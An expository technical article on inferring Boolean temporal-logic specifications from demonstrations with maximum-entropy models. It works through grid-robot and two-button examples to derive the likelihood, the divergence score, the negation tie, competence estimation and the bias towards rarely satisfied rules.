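# Maximum-entropy models of demonstrators who try to satisfy a Boolean temporal specification

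## The problem of inferring a rule from behaviour

Specification inference from demonstrations means working out which rule an agent was trying to follow, given a record of what it did and a model of the environment where it acted. The agent may be a person steering a robot, a driver in traffic or a machine. The rule is Boolean, meaning that a complete episode of behaviour either satisfies or violates it. Researchers write such rules as temporal logic formulas or as finite automata. Temporal logic has operators such as "always", "once" and "since", while a finite automaton reads a sequence of events and accepts or rejects it.

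The maximum-entropy approach to this problem began with *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017), which assumed that the demonstrator satisfies the rule with some probability and is otherwise as random as possible. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) adapted the idea to environments with chance events. Vazquez-Chanlatte's doctoral thesis, *Specifications from Demonstrations* (2022), collected and extended the definitions.

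### A robot that must dry off

All three works use the same kind of example. A robot moves north, south, east or west on a grid, one tile at a time, and senses the colour of the tile it stands on. Yellow tiles recharge it, red tiles are lava, blue tiles are water and brown tiles dry it. The robot must reach a yellow tile without touching a red one. If it touches a blue tile, it must visit a brown one before going to a yellow one.

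A model of this environment has four parts: a finite set of states S (here, the tiles), a starting state s₀, a finite set of actions A, and transition probabilities δ(s, a, s′) = Pr(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. On a grid without wind, each action has one certain result. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) uses an 8-by-8 grid where wind pushes the robot down with probability 1/32, whatever action it chooses. The next state depends only on the present state and action (the "Markov" property). Adding a numerical reward would turn the model into a Markov decision process, but here the objective is unknown.

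A trace is a finite sequence of states and actions, and the horizon τ is the number of steps in it. A demonstration is a trace that the demonstrator produced. A specification φ is the set of traces that satisfy a rule. The set of all traces is the specification "true", the empty set is "false", and "not φ" contains every trace that is not in φ. Fixing the horizon ensures that a requirement such as "recharge before step 20" is either met or violated by the end of the episode.

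There are too many such sets to consider one by one. Ten steps on a calm grid allow 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, action sequences, and a specification may admit or exclude each resulting trace separately. That makes 2^1,048,576 specifications, and almost none of them has a description much shorter than a list of its members. Inference is therefore restricted to a set Φ of candidate rules with short descriptions.

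### Reading the drying rule

Three past-time temporal operators are enough to express the robot's task. "Historically a", written H a, holds at a step if a has held at every step so far. "Once b", written P b, holds if b has held at some step so far. "a since b", written a S b, holds if b held at some step so far and a has held at every step after that one. The present step counts as part of the past in all three. Ulus (2026), in *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future*, derives the first two from the third by defining P b as "true S b" and H a as "not once not-a". A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at its last step.

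The first half of the robot's task is then H(¬red) ∧ P yellow: it has never been on red, and it has been on yellow at least once. The drying rule takes more work:

H((yellow ∧ P blue) ⇒ (¬blue S brown))

In the formula, "P blue" means that the robot has touched water at some point, and "yellow ∧ P blue" adds that it is on a charging tile now. "¬blue S brown" means that it has visited a drying tile and has not touched water since. The arrow means that whenever "yellow ∧ P blue" is true, "¬blue S brown" must be true as well, and the outer H requires this to have held at every step. The clause "P blue" is needed because "since" requires an actual visit to brown. Without the clause, a robot that had never been wet would break the rule by recharging before it had visited a drying tile.

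The table follows one trace through the formula. The robot gets wet, dries, recharges, gets wet again and recharges without drying.

| Step | Tile | yellow ∧ P blue | ¬blue S brown | Drying rule so far | Monitor state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blank | no | no | holds | dry |
| 2 | blue | no | no | holds | wet |
| 3 | brown | no | yes | holds | dry |
| 4 | yellow | yes | yes | holds | dry |
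| 5 | blue | no | no | holds | wet |
| 6 | yellow | yes | no | broken | failed |

The last column shows the state of a monitor, a finite automaton that reads the trace tile by tile and determines whether it satisfies the specification. The monitor starts in the state "dry". Blue moves it to "wet", and brown moves it back. Yellow moves it from "wet" to "failed", which it never leaves. In all other cases the state stays the same. The monitor accepts any trace that does not end in "failed".

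Past-time formulas are easy to turn into such machines. *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* (Havelund and Roşu, 2002) showed that each operator can be evaluated by looking back only one step. For example, "a since b" is true now if b is true now, or if a is true now and "a since b" was true one step ago. A program can therefore keep one bit per subformula for the present step and one for the step before, and discard the rest of the trace. Its memory use stays constant as the trace grows, and its running time is proportional to the trace's length.

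The monitor for "avoid lava and recharge" also needs three states: still searching, recharged and burnt. Running it alongside the drying monitor gives nine pairs of states. All the pairs from which success is impossible can be merged into one state, so five states are enough for the whole task. Every specification with a fixed horizon has a monitor, as Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia note, but in the worst case the monitor has to store the entire history, and its number of states grows exponentially with the horizon.

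### Inverse reinforcement learning and maximum entropy

The older way to explain an agent's behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning. It represents the objective as a reward, a number attached to each state, and scores a trace by summing the rewards along it. The analyst looks for a reward under which the observed behaviour is optimal or close to it. Too many rewards meet this condition; a reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every demonstration optimal. Even a known reward doesn't determine what the agent will do, since many policies (rules for choosing actions) can be optimal for it. Under the zero reward, acting at random and repeating one action for ever are equally good but produce quite different traces.

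*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) chooses a probability distribution over possible behaviours using the principle of maximum entropy, which Jaynes set out in 1957. The entropy of a distribution P over traces ξ is −Σ P(ξ) log P(ξ). It is zero when one trace has probability 1 and greatest when all traces are equally probable. The principle is to choose the distribution with the greatest entropy among those that agree with what is known. Any other choice would favour some traces over others without evidence for doing so.

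What Ziebart and colleagues took as known was the average of certain features in the demonstrations, such as miles of motorway or the number of left turns. If f(ξ) lists the feature totals of a trace, then in an environment without chance events the distribution with the greatest entropy is

P(ξ) = exp(θ · f(ξ)) / Z(θ)

θ is a list of weights, one per feature, and θ · f(ξ) is the trace's total reward. The partition function Z is the sum of the numerator over all traces, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Traces with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a trace's probability by e.

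This differs from modelling one choice at a time. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch of road. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. A model that weighs only the options at each junction gives the separate route a half and the others a quarter each, because of where the roads fork. Ziebart and colleagues also tested the method on recorded trips by Pittsburgh taxi drivers. They discarded about 30 per cent of roughly 13,000 trips as too short, too cyclic or too noisy, and trained the model on a fifth of the rest. On the 7,403 trips held back for testing, the model's predicted routes matched 78.8 per cent of the distance driven. The best alternative matched 77.7 per cent, a small but statistically significant difference, and predicting the fastest route matched 72.4 per cent.

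### Why infer a rule and not a reward

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues kept the principle and replaced the reward with a Boolean specification. They gave three reasons, which concern memory, combination and stability.

The clearest problem is memory. A reward attached to tiles cannot express the drying rule, because the same yellow tile is right for a dry robot and wrong for a wet one. The usual remedy is to add the missing fact to the state, so that "on yellow and wet" becomes a separate state. This works for an engineer who already knows the task, but an observer trying to discover the task does not know which facts about the past matter. Adding the whole history makes the number of states grow exponentially with the length of the episode, which researchers call the curse of history.

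The second reason is that rules can be combined with logical operations. The traces that satisfy "A and B" are the ones that belong to both sets, and those that satisfy "A or B" belong to at least one. Rewards have no equivalent operations, and the result of adding them depends on their relative scales. If a robot gets 10 points for recharging and loses 5 for touching lava, maximising the sum will lead it to cross a lava tile to reach a charger it cannot reach otherwise. That trace violates the rule "recharge and avoid lava" however the rewards are scaled. The drawback is that a Boolean rule ranks all failures equally, so a robot that cannot satisfy both parts gets no guidance about which one to give up.

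Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used an example to show that a learned reward can be unstable when the environment changes. They removed the water and drying tiles from the grid and used maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to find a reward for "recharge while avoiding lava". They paired it with a discount factor of 0.69, which means that a reward k steps away is multiplied by 0.69ᵏ. A robot maximising the discounted sum went round the lava and recharged. Then they deleted one charging tile, in the top left of the grid, and changed nothing else. The best path under the same reward now ran through the lava to another charger.

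This can happen because of the discount. Four extra steps cut a charger's value to less than a quarter (0.69⁴ ≈ 0.23), so once the near charger is gone, a long safe detour can be worth less than a shortcut through lava, even after the penalty. The learned numbers separated good paths from bad ones only on the original grid. A different discount factor would fix this case, but someone would have to notice the fault and choose the new value by hand. The formula H(¬red) ∧ P yellow needs no such fix. Different traces satisfy it when the grid changes, but a trace through lava still fails.

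Later work on inverse reinforcement learning shows that the lava example counts against rewards learned in a single environment, not against learned rewards in general. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) agree that demonstrations from one environment only partly determine the reward, and that the result may not transfer. But demonstrations from as few as two environments with sufficiently different dynamics can remove the ambiguity, and their method chooses which environments to use so that fewer demonstrations are needed. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also covers transfer to a new environment, possibly with a different discount factor, and notes that the transferred reward is well defined only after the analyst fixes a normalisation. The guarantees of Villin and colleagues assume,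 however, that the expert optimises one fixed reward built from features the learner already knows. The drying rule breaks that assumption unless "wet" is among the features, which brings the argument back to memory.

Boolean rules also face the standard objection that some objectives are matters of degree. "Run as fast as possible" does not divide traces into successes and failures. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues concede this, but use the example of a race to show that a Boolean rule can still produce such behaviour. If there is some chance ε at every step that a rival wins, a runner who needs n steps wins with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is largest when n is smallest, so anyone trying to satisfy the rule "win the race" will run as fast as possible. The answer works, but it moves the reason for speed from the rule to the environment, so an observer whose model leaves out the rivals cannot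 explain why the runner hurries.

A Boolean rule can still be the wrong rule. Vazquez-Chanlatte warns that even experts find formal specifications hard to write and that people will sometimes specify the wrong behaviour. This is a major reason to infer specifications from demonstrations.

### What the observer has to find

The demonstrations come without labels, whereas much work on learning temporal formulas starts from traces already sorted into good and bad. For example, Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, look for the smallest formula that separates the two groups when faulty sensors may have corrupted the traces. An unlabelled demonstration may even be a failure. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia show a robot that heads for a yellow tile while avoiding red ones, but the wind prevents it from completing the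 task. An onlooker who knows about the wind can still guess the robot's goal by distinguishing the moves it attempted from the places where it ended up.

Detours also give evidence about the task. In one demonstration from *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, the robot slips into water, then goes out of its way to a brown tile before moving on. The detour seems odd to an observer who knows only that the robot avoids lava and is trying to recharge, but it is expected if the task also includes drying off.

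The 2017 paper states the problem as a triple (M, X, Φ): the environment M, the collection of demonstrations X and the candidate set Φ. A solution is a specification in Φ with the highest probability given the other two. By Bayes' rule this is the φ that maximises

Pr(X | M, φ) · Pr(φ)

The second factor is the prior, which is how plausible the rule is before anyone sees the demonstrations. It can favour short formulas over long ones. The demonstrator's competence p, the probability that it satisfies its own rule, is normally also unknown.

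In the paper's experiment, the robot is already given the rules that it must recharge and avoid lava, and a human operator gives five demonstrations to convey the remaining rule, about drying off. The method chooses from 930 candidate specifications, including odd ones such as H(red ⇒ (¬brown S blue)), roughly "be wet before entering lava". It returned exactly the drying rule. This shows that the inference can work, but it gives little evidence of how often it does, because the experiment covered a single scenario on a small grid and the right answer was among the candidates.

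The observer could not have found that answer just by checking which candidates the demonstrations satisfy. Every demonstration satisfies the specification "true", which permits everything, and also the specification that contains only those five traces. The choice between such extremes and the drying rule depends on the first factor, Pr(X | M, φ), which is undefined until the observer adopts a model of how someone trying to satisfy a given rule behaves.

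## The likelihood of a demonstration and the score of a specification

The model that Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2018 uses only the competence p and the principle of maximum entropy. These are enough to determine the probability of every trace, and the resulting formula is simple enough to use by hand.

### From an exponential to two multipliers

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues start from the exponential distribution of Ziebart and colleagues and replace its list of features with a single one, φ(ξ), which equals 1 if the trace satisfies the rule and 0 if it does not. The average of this feature is the probability of success, so matching the average means setting that probability to p. With λ as the weight on the feature, the distribution is

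Pr(ξ) = w(ξ) · exp(λφ(ξ)) / Z

The weight λ is the demonstrator's rationality, which sets how strongly it leans towards satisfying the rule. At zero it acts at random.

The factor w(ξ) is the product of the transition probabilities δ along the trace. On a grid without wind, it equals 1 for every possible trace. When there is wind, it accounts for the chance outcomes that the demonstrator can't control. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, likewise limits the plain exponential form to deterministic environments and adds a term for the dynamics in stochastic ones. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues call their version with w an approximation, and it can be badly wrong when outcomes are random because it lets the modelled demonstrator assume that chance will favour it.

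Since φ takes only two values, the sum Z has only two parts. Let W₁ be the total of w(ξ) over the traces that satisfy the rule, and W₀ the total over those that violate it. Then

Z = e^λ · W₁ + W₀

The satisfying traces must have a total probability of p, and the violating ones must share the remaining 1 − p:

e^λ · W₁ / Z = p  and  W₀ / Z = 1 − p

The first equation gives e^λ / Z = p / W₁, and the second gives 1 / Z = (1 − p) / W₀. Substituting these into the starting formula removes λ and Z, so a satisfying trace ξ has probability w(ξ) · p / W₁ and a violating trace ξ has probability w(ξ) · (1 − p) / W₀.

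The last step expresses W₁ and W₀ in terms of random action. If there are |A| actions and τ steps, a demonstrator acting uniformly at random picks each action sequence with probability 1/|A|^τ. It therefore produces the trace ξ with probability w(ξ)/|A|^τ, written Pr₀(ξ) from here on. For any one action sequence, the chances of its possible outcomes add up to 1, so W₁ + W₀ = |A|^τ. The random satisfaction rate q, the probability that random action satisfies the rule, is then W₁/|A|^τ. Substituting gives the closed form:

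Pr(ξ) = Pr₀(ξ) · p/q, if ξ satisfies φ

Pr(ξ) = Pr₀(ξ) · (1 − p)/(1 − q), if ξ violates φ

A simple procedure produces the same distribution. It begins with the toss of a coin that lands heads with probability p. After heads, the procedure runs whole episodes of random action until one satisfies the rule. After tails, it runs them until one violates the rule. The last episode is the demonstration. The way the modelled demonstrator succeeds or fails is therefore random, and on a calm grid a near miss is no more likely than any other failure.

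Jeffrey's rule, from the theory of belief revision, also explains why only two multipliers appear. The rule applies when someone learns a new probability for an event without learning whether the event happened. It rescales the probabilities inside the event by one factor and those outside it by another. *Updating Probabilities* (2014) records the standard result that, among all distributions that give the event its new probability, this rescaling produces the one closest to the old distribution. Closeness here is measured by relative entropy, which is smaller the less two distributions differ and zero only when they are identical. In our case, the old distribution is random action and the event is success at φ. On a calm grid, random action makes all traces equally likely, so the distribution closest to random action is also the one with maximum entropy.

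### Rationality and the size of the reward

Dividing one of the two equations for p and 1 − p by the other gives the value of λ:

e^λ = [p / (1 − p)] / [q / (1 − q)]

Here p/(1 − p) is the odds of success for the demonstrator, and q/(1 − q) is the odds for random action. With logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), the logarithm of the odds, Vazquez-Chanlatte writes the result as

λ = logit(p) − logit(q)

Rationality is the demonstrator's log-odds of success minus the log-odds of success by chance. It is zero when p = q and negative when the demonstrator does worse than chance. It grows without limit as p approaches 1, because an exponential model with a finite λ always leaves some probability of failure.

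So far a success has earned a reward of 1 and a failure 0, but any two different rewards would give the same fitted distribution. Suppose a success earns a, a failure earns b, and the weight on reward is θ. A satisfying trace then has the factor e^(θa) and a violating trace has e^(θb). Dividing both factors by e^(θb) leaves e^(θ(a−b)) and 1 without changing the normalised distribution. The distribution therefore depends only on the product θ(a − b), and matching p requires that product to equal λ. With rewards of 10 and −5, the fitted θ is λ/15, and every trace has the same probability as with rewards of 1 and 0.

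Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia reach the same conclusion by noting that the expected reward, ap + b(1 − p), determines p and vice versa. They exclude only the case a = b = 0, but the argument fails whenever a = b, because the expected reward is then the same for every p and no value of θ can move the demonstrator away from random action. If a and b differ, the observer has no reward scale to tune.

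### A world with two buttons

To illustrate the formula, suppose that a demonstrator presses one of two buttons, g or r, at each of three steps, and that p = 0.9. There are eight possible traces, from ggg to rrr, and random action produces each with probability 1/8.

Under the rule "always g", only ggg counts as a success, so q = 1/8. The multiplier for success is 0.9/0.125 = 7.2, which raises the probability of ggg from 0.125 to 0.9. The other seven traces share the remaining 0.1. The odds of success are 9 for the demonstrator and 1/7 for random action, so λ = ln 63 ≈ 4.14.

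Under the specification "g at least once", every trace except rrr is a success, so q = 7/8. The multiplier is now 0.9/0.875, or about 1.03, and ggg has probability only 0.129. The value of λ is ln(9/7) ≈ 0.25.

| Trace | Random action | "Always g" | "g at least once" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ggg | 0.125 | 0.900 | 0.129 |
| each of the six mixed traces | 0.125 | 0.014 | 0.129 |
| rrr | 0.125 | 0.014 | 0.100 |

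A single demonstration of ggg is therefore seven times as likely under "always g" as under "g at least once". Assuming "g at least once" barely changes the prediction from that of random action, because random action already satisfies the rule most of the time. A demonstration of ggr, however, is nine times as likely under "g at least once" as under "always g".

Because λ depends on q, demonstrators with the same rationality λ succeed at different rates on different rules. At λ = 4.14, a demonstrator attempting "g at least once" would succeed 99.8 per cent of the time. At λ = 0.25, one attempting "always g" would succeed 15.5 per cent of the time. Holding λ fixed across candidates therefore means assuming that people are far better at easy rules than at hard ones, whereas holding p fixed means assuming that they are equally good at both. Neither assumption is obviously true, but p has the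 advantage that anyone can estimate it by counting successes.

### Several demonstrations

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues treat the demonstrations as independent draws from the same distribution, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose that there are m of them, N of which satisfy φ. The probability of the whole collection under φ, divided by its probability under random action, is

(p/q)^N · ((1 − p)/(1 − q))^(m−N)

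This is the relative likelihood. The terms Pr₀(ξ) have cancelled, and since they are the same for every candidate, ranking rules by relative likelihood gives the same order as ranking them by likelihood. Its logarithm is easier to handle:

L(φ) = N · ln(p/q) + (m − N) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The score is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. Each additional nat multiplies the relative likelihood by e, or about 2.72. The specification "true", whose model is random action, scores zero. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia use it as the baseline for their reported results.

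In the two-button world, suppose the demonstrations are ggg, ggg and ggr, and p is still 0.9. "Always g" has two successes and one failure, so its score is 2 ln 7.2 + ln 0.114 ≈ 1.78 nats. "g at least once" has three successes, each adding 0.028 nats, so its score is 0.08. The demonstrations are therefore about 5.4 times as likely under the stricter rule, even though one of them violates it.

The formula depends on the demonstrations only through N and m. The observer checks each trace against the rule, counts the successes and calculates q, which is in general a hard counting problem. How a trace satisfies the rule makes no difference. If a person finds one good path and repeats it five times out of habit, this arguably gives less evidence than five separate attempts would, but the formula counts every repetition in full because it assumes the demonstrations are independent.

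The score takes a more familiar form when p is the observed satisfaction rate, N/m. Replacing N with mp and m − N with m(1 − p) gives

L(φ) = m · [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

The expression in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or relative entropy, between two coins that land heads with probabilities p and q. It is zero when p = q and grows as the two move apart. Multiplied by m, it is the score that Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use to rank candidates. This score also equals m times the relative entropy between the full modelled distribution over traces and the distribution under random action, because the model changes only the balance between success and failure.

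Because failures have a finite cost, a rule can win even if some demonstrations break it. Suppose that there are five demonstrations. Random action satisfies rule A with probability 0.1, and four of the five demonstrations satisfy it. Random action satisfies rule B with probability 0.5, and all five demonstrations satisfy it. With p at the observed rate for each rule, the scores are

A: 4 ln(0.8/0.1) + ln(0.2/0.9) ≈ 8.3 − 1.5 = 6.8 nats

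B: 5 ln(1/0.5) ≈ 3.5 nats

Rule A makes the demonstrations about 910 times as likely as random action does, and rule B makes them 32 times as likely. An observer who kept only the rules that every demonstration satisfies would have rejected A. Even if two of the five demonstrations failed A, it would score about 3.8 nats, slightly more than B, but with three failures its score would drop to 1.6 nats.

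This tolerance is useful when demonstrators make mistakes, but it also shows how much the ranking depends on q. Four successes at a rule that random actions satisfy 10% of the time outweigh five successes at a rule that random actions satisfy 50% of the time. This preference for small q can lead to overfitting.

### A rule and its negation

Awkwardly, the divergence score is the same for a specification and its negation. Suppose that all five demonstrations in the two-button world are ggg. For "always g", the observed rate is 1 and q is 1/8, so the score is 5 ln 8, or 10.4 nats. For its negation, "r at least once", the observed rate is 0 and q is 7/8. The divergence between coins with these two rates is also ln 8, so "r at least once" gets the same high score even though nobody pressed r in any of the five demonstrations.

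Every rule φ has exactly the same score as its negation. Negating φ exchanges successes with failures, p with 1 − p, and q with 1 − q, which only swaps the two terms of the formula. More fundamentally, a demonstrator that satisfies φ with probability p is the same as one that satisfies "not φ" with probability 1 − p. Both descriptions give every trace the same probability, so no number of demonstrations can distinguish them.

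An assumption about intent separates φ from "not φ". Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues require p ≥ q, meaning that a demonstrator must satisfy its own rule at least as often as random action would. If p > q for φ, then 1 − p < 1 − q, so "not φ" fails this condition. In the example, "r at least once" is ruled out because random action would have satisfied it seven times in eight and the demonstrator never did.

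The condition is reasonable for someone who is trying to show a task, but it can mislead the observer when data are scarce. If a demonstrator with a true competence of 0.7 at a rule with q = 0.5 gives three demonstrations, at most one succeeds with probability 0.216. The observed rate is then 1/3 or 0, which is below q, so the observer discards the correct rule and its negation becomes eligible. The observer makes the same error when a demonstrator has misunderstood the controls and does consistently worse than chance, but in that case more demonstrations reinforce the error.

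### Assuming the competence or estimating it

The negation tie arises only because the observer estimates p separately for each rule. If the observer instead assumes p is 0.9 for every candidate, five demonstrations of ggg give "always g" a score of 9.9 nats and "r at least once" −1.1. Vazquez-Chanlatte's thesis recommends assuming a value for p when there are few demonstrations and estimating it when there are many.

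The estimate N/m is the value of p that makes the demonstrations most likely, so estimating p shows each rule in its best light. The cost of assuming some other value has an exact form. It lowers the score by m times the divergence between a coin with the observed rate and a coin with the assumed one. A rule can lose points in this way because the demonstrations satisfy it less often than the observer expected, or more often. Here is how the choice affects the two rules from the earlier comparison:

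| Competence | Rule A (q = 0.1, four of five succeed) | Rule B (q = 0.5, all five succeed) |
|---|---|---|
| estimated for each rule | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| fixed at 0.6 | 6.4 | 0.9 |
| fixed at 0.9 | 6.6 | 2.9 |
| fixed at 0.99 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| fixed at 0.999 | 2.4 | 3.5 |

The ranking does not depend on p over most of its range. It reverses at about 0.997, where the observer is so sure of the demonstrator's competence that a single failure lowers a specification's score by more than a low q raises it. Since assuming greater competence makes each failure count more heavily, an observer with no firm view of the demonstrator's competence should avoid values of p close to 1.

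Fitting p and fixing it give very different results when there is only one demonstration. The fitted p can only be 0 or 1. If the demonstration satisfies the rule, p is 1 and the score is ln(1/q). If it doesn't, p is 0, which is below q, and the rule is eliminated. Fitting p could therefore never identify the intended rule from a single failed demonstration. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia wanted to interpret such a demonstration, by a windblown robot that never completed its task, and they fixed p at 0.9. In another experiment, with six demonstrations, one of which failed, they fitted p to each rule.

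Estimates from small samples also tend to be extreme. A demonstrator with a competence of 0.9 has a 0.59 probability of succeeding in all of five attempts, which gives an estimate of 1. This has little effect on comparisons between rules, since it adds only about half a nat to the score. But the estimate is a poor basis for prediction, because the fitted model assigns zero probability to any future failure.

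A fixed competence also causes trouble with rules that are very easy to satisfy. If q is 0.95, an assumed competence of 0.9 describes a demonstrator who leans slightly towards breaking the rule, with λ ≈ −0.75. The condition p ≥ q removes such candidates even if every demonstration satisfies them. No trace violates "true", so an observer who wants it as a baseline has to give it a competence of 1, whatever value the other candidates have.

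### What the score measures

Vazquez-Chanlatte points out that, by Sanov's theorem, the divergence score also measures how atypical the demonstrations would be if the demonstrator had been acting at random.

Sanov's theorem concerns the proportions of different outcomes in a long series of independent trials, and how quickly the probability of unusual proportions shrinks as the series grows. Here each demonstration is a trial with two outcomes, success or failure, so the coin-tossing case is enough. Burenev, Cloete and colleagues (2025), in *An introduction to large deviations with applications in physics*, derive it from the binomial formula. If a coin lands heads with probability q, the probability of exactly N heads in m tosses is

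[m! / (N! (m − N)!)] · q^N · (1 − q)^(m−N)

Replacing each factorial n! with the approximation nⁿe⁻ⁿ and writing s for the proportion N/m turns this into

e^(−m · D), where D = s ln(s/q) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − q))

D is the same divergence as before. When the observed rate replaces s, the exponent is the negative of the score. If the score is 6.8 nats, the probability that random action would satisfy the rule as often as the demonstrator did is therefore roughly e^(−6.8), or one in 910. Sanov proved the result for any finite number of outcomes. Burenev and colleagues note that Boltzmann had done the same calculation 80 years earlier for the energies of gas particles.

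The approximation is rough with so few demonstrations. *The concentration game* (2026) gives bounds that hold for samples of any size. For a trial with two outcomes, the exact probability of the observed count is at most e^(−mD) and at least e^(−mD)/(m + 1)². For rule A, these bounds are about 0.0011 and 0.00003, and the true value is 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.00045. For rule B, the upper bound equals the exact probability, 1/32, that random action satisfies the rule five times in a row. With 50 demonstrations and the same satisfaction rate, A would score 68 nats, and the factor (m + 1)² would contribute less than 8 nats of uncertainty, so the relative error shrinks quickly as demonstrations are added.

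A high score is evidence against random action, but it is not direct evidence that the demonstrator had this rule in mind. Someone who always presses g also presses g first every time. Random action does that with probability 1/2, so after five demonstrations the rule "g first" scores 3.5 nats, even though the demonstrator was not aiming at it. Only the comparison with "always g", which scores 10.4 nats, shows that "g first" is the weaker explanation.

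A given score is less impressive for the best of many candidate rules than for a rule chosen in advance. For any one rule that passes the better-than-random test, the probability that random action scores at least s is no more than e^(−s), by a standard inequality called the Chernoff bound. For a set of rules, the probability that random action scores at least s on one or more of them is no more than e^(−s) times the number of rules. The robot experiment with the drying rule had 930 candidates, so at 6.8 nats this bound is about 930/910, which is above 1 and therefore excludes nothing. The winner would need about 11.4 nats to bring the bound down to 1 per cent. The real probability is lower than the bound, since many candidates overlap.

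Demonstrations can replace uniformly random action as the standard of comparison. *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025) deals with spatial rules about how a person arranges objects. It uses a set of demonstrations made without the intended rule to estimate the probability that a demonstration would satisfy a candidate rule unintentionally. This probability takes the place of q. If every real demonstration satisfies the candidate, a small value supports it, just as a small q does.

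A measured baseline accounts for the habits of people who have no particular rule in mind. They may put cups upright and keep things away from the edge of the table, and an observer who compared them with random placement could mistake these habits for instructions. Measuring the baseline requires extra data. To limit the amount needed, the method treats the objects in a scene as independent and multiplies their separate probabilities. If each of four objects had an even chance of meeting the rule by accident, the whole arrangement would have a chance of 1/16. The paper says that independence may not be realistic but reports good results with it in a study with human participants.

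### Counting violations

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, had already used random action as the standard of comparison, in a method that has no likelihood. They looked for formulas that the observed behaviour satisfies and random behaviour does not. They rejected a yes-or-no cost because it is the same for a trace that breaks an "always" rule once and a trace that breaks it at every step.

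Their alternative, the violation cost, is the smallest number of steps one must delete from a trace for the rest to satisfy the formula. A discount factor makes later steps count for less. Without the discount, the trace ggr has a cost of 1 under "always g", and rrr has a cost of 3. The average over all eight traces is 1.5, which is the expected cost of random action. Subtracting this average gives −0.5 for ggr and +1.5 for rrr, where lower is better. The maximum-entropy model instead gives both traces the same low probability, because both violate the formula.

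Kasenberg and Scheutz use formulas about infinite traces, so they have to assume what happens after a demonstration ends. They assume that the demonstrator acts randomly. They admit that this is probably wrong, but it avoids giving the demonstrator credit for good behaviour that nobody saw.

They also compare two ways of applying the cost. The state-based version uses where the demonstrator ended up. The action-based version is meant to capture what the demonstrator was trying to do. It calculates the expected cost of a policy that chooses at random among the actions the demonstrator took in each situation. A second objective, minimising the number of symbols in the formula, favours simple rules. A genetic algorithm evolves a population of formulas and keeps those for which no other formula is both simpler and a better fit.

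One test world shows why the distinction between states and actions matters. It has a good state and a bad state, and the action "try" leads to the good one only 1 per cent of the time. The demonstrator wants to be in the good state at all times, so it keeps trying and nearly always fails. In 18 of 20 runs, the state-based version returned only the formula "always false", which no behaviour can satisfy. That formula tied with the correct one, "always good", on fit and length. The action-based version included "always good" among its answers in all 20 runs, though some longer formulas fitted better.

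The Boolean score with an estimated competence would not have found this rule, since every demonstration violates it and the estimate of p is therefore zero. Vazquez-Chanlatte suggests bringing degrees of violation into the maximum-entropy model by supposing that the demonstrator sometimes fails to notice an event. For example, a robot that crosses the corner of a lava tile and carries on may not have noticed the lava. Ten such lapses are far less plausible than one, so a trace with fewer violations becomes more likely, although the rule is still Boolean.

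In the other test world, a robot vacuum cleaner with a limited battery had to keep vacuuming until the room was clean. The method never recovered the intended formula in 20 runs. It preferred "the room is always eventually clean", which fits slightly better and has three symbols instead of five. Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that the simpler formulas they found may describe the behaviour better than the intended one. That is fair for these demonstrations, since all three were identical. The runs were also slow, and the action-based version took about nine hours on average in this world of 77 states.

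Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia object to the method's speed and to its lack of a likelihood that Bayesian inference could use. A difference of half a violation does not translate into odds, so the method has no principled way to weigh a better fit against a longer formula. Kasenberg and Scheutz leave that choice to the system's designer. With a likelihood, the prior Pr(φ) determines the trade-off. Vazquez-Chanlatte uses a prior that falls exponentially with the size of the rule. If each extra symbol halved the prior probability, it would lower the log prior by ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Rule A's lead of 3.3 nats over rule B would then outweigh four extra symbols but not five.

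## Why the score favours rarely satisfied specifications

An observer has to weigh a rule's fit against its length because the likelihood alone favours the strictest rule that the demonstrations satisfy. If every trace that satisfies a rule φ also satisfies another rule φ′, and the demonstrations satisfy both, then φ scores at least as high as φ′, whatever the two rules are about.

### Nested rules

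Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prove this in two steps. Removing traces from a set cannot make random action more likely to land in it, so q is no larger for φ than for φ′. It remains to see how the score L changes with q while the number of demonstrations m and the number of successes N stay the same. Differentiating the formula gives

dL/dq = (mq − N) / (q(1 − q))

The slope is negative whenever q is below N/m, the observed satisfaction rate. Lowering q therefore raises the score as long as the demonstrator succeeds more often than random action would. Once q rises above N/m, the better-than-random condition eliminates the rule. The 2017 paper derives the same result from the convexity of the divergence. The inequality is reversed in its statement of the lemma but correct in the proof.

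If every demonstration satisfies both φ and φ′ and the competence p is the same for both, φ leads φ′ by a factor of q′/q per demonstration, or (q′/q)^m over m demonstrations. If rules are nested and the same demonstrations satisfy each of them, the innermost rule therefore scores highest, which also shortens the search for the best candidate.

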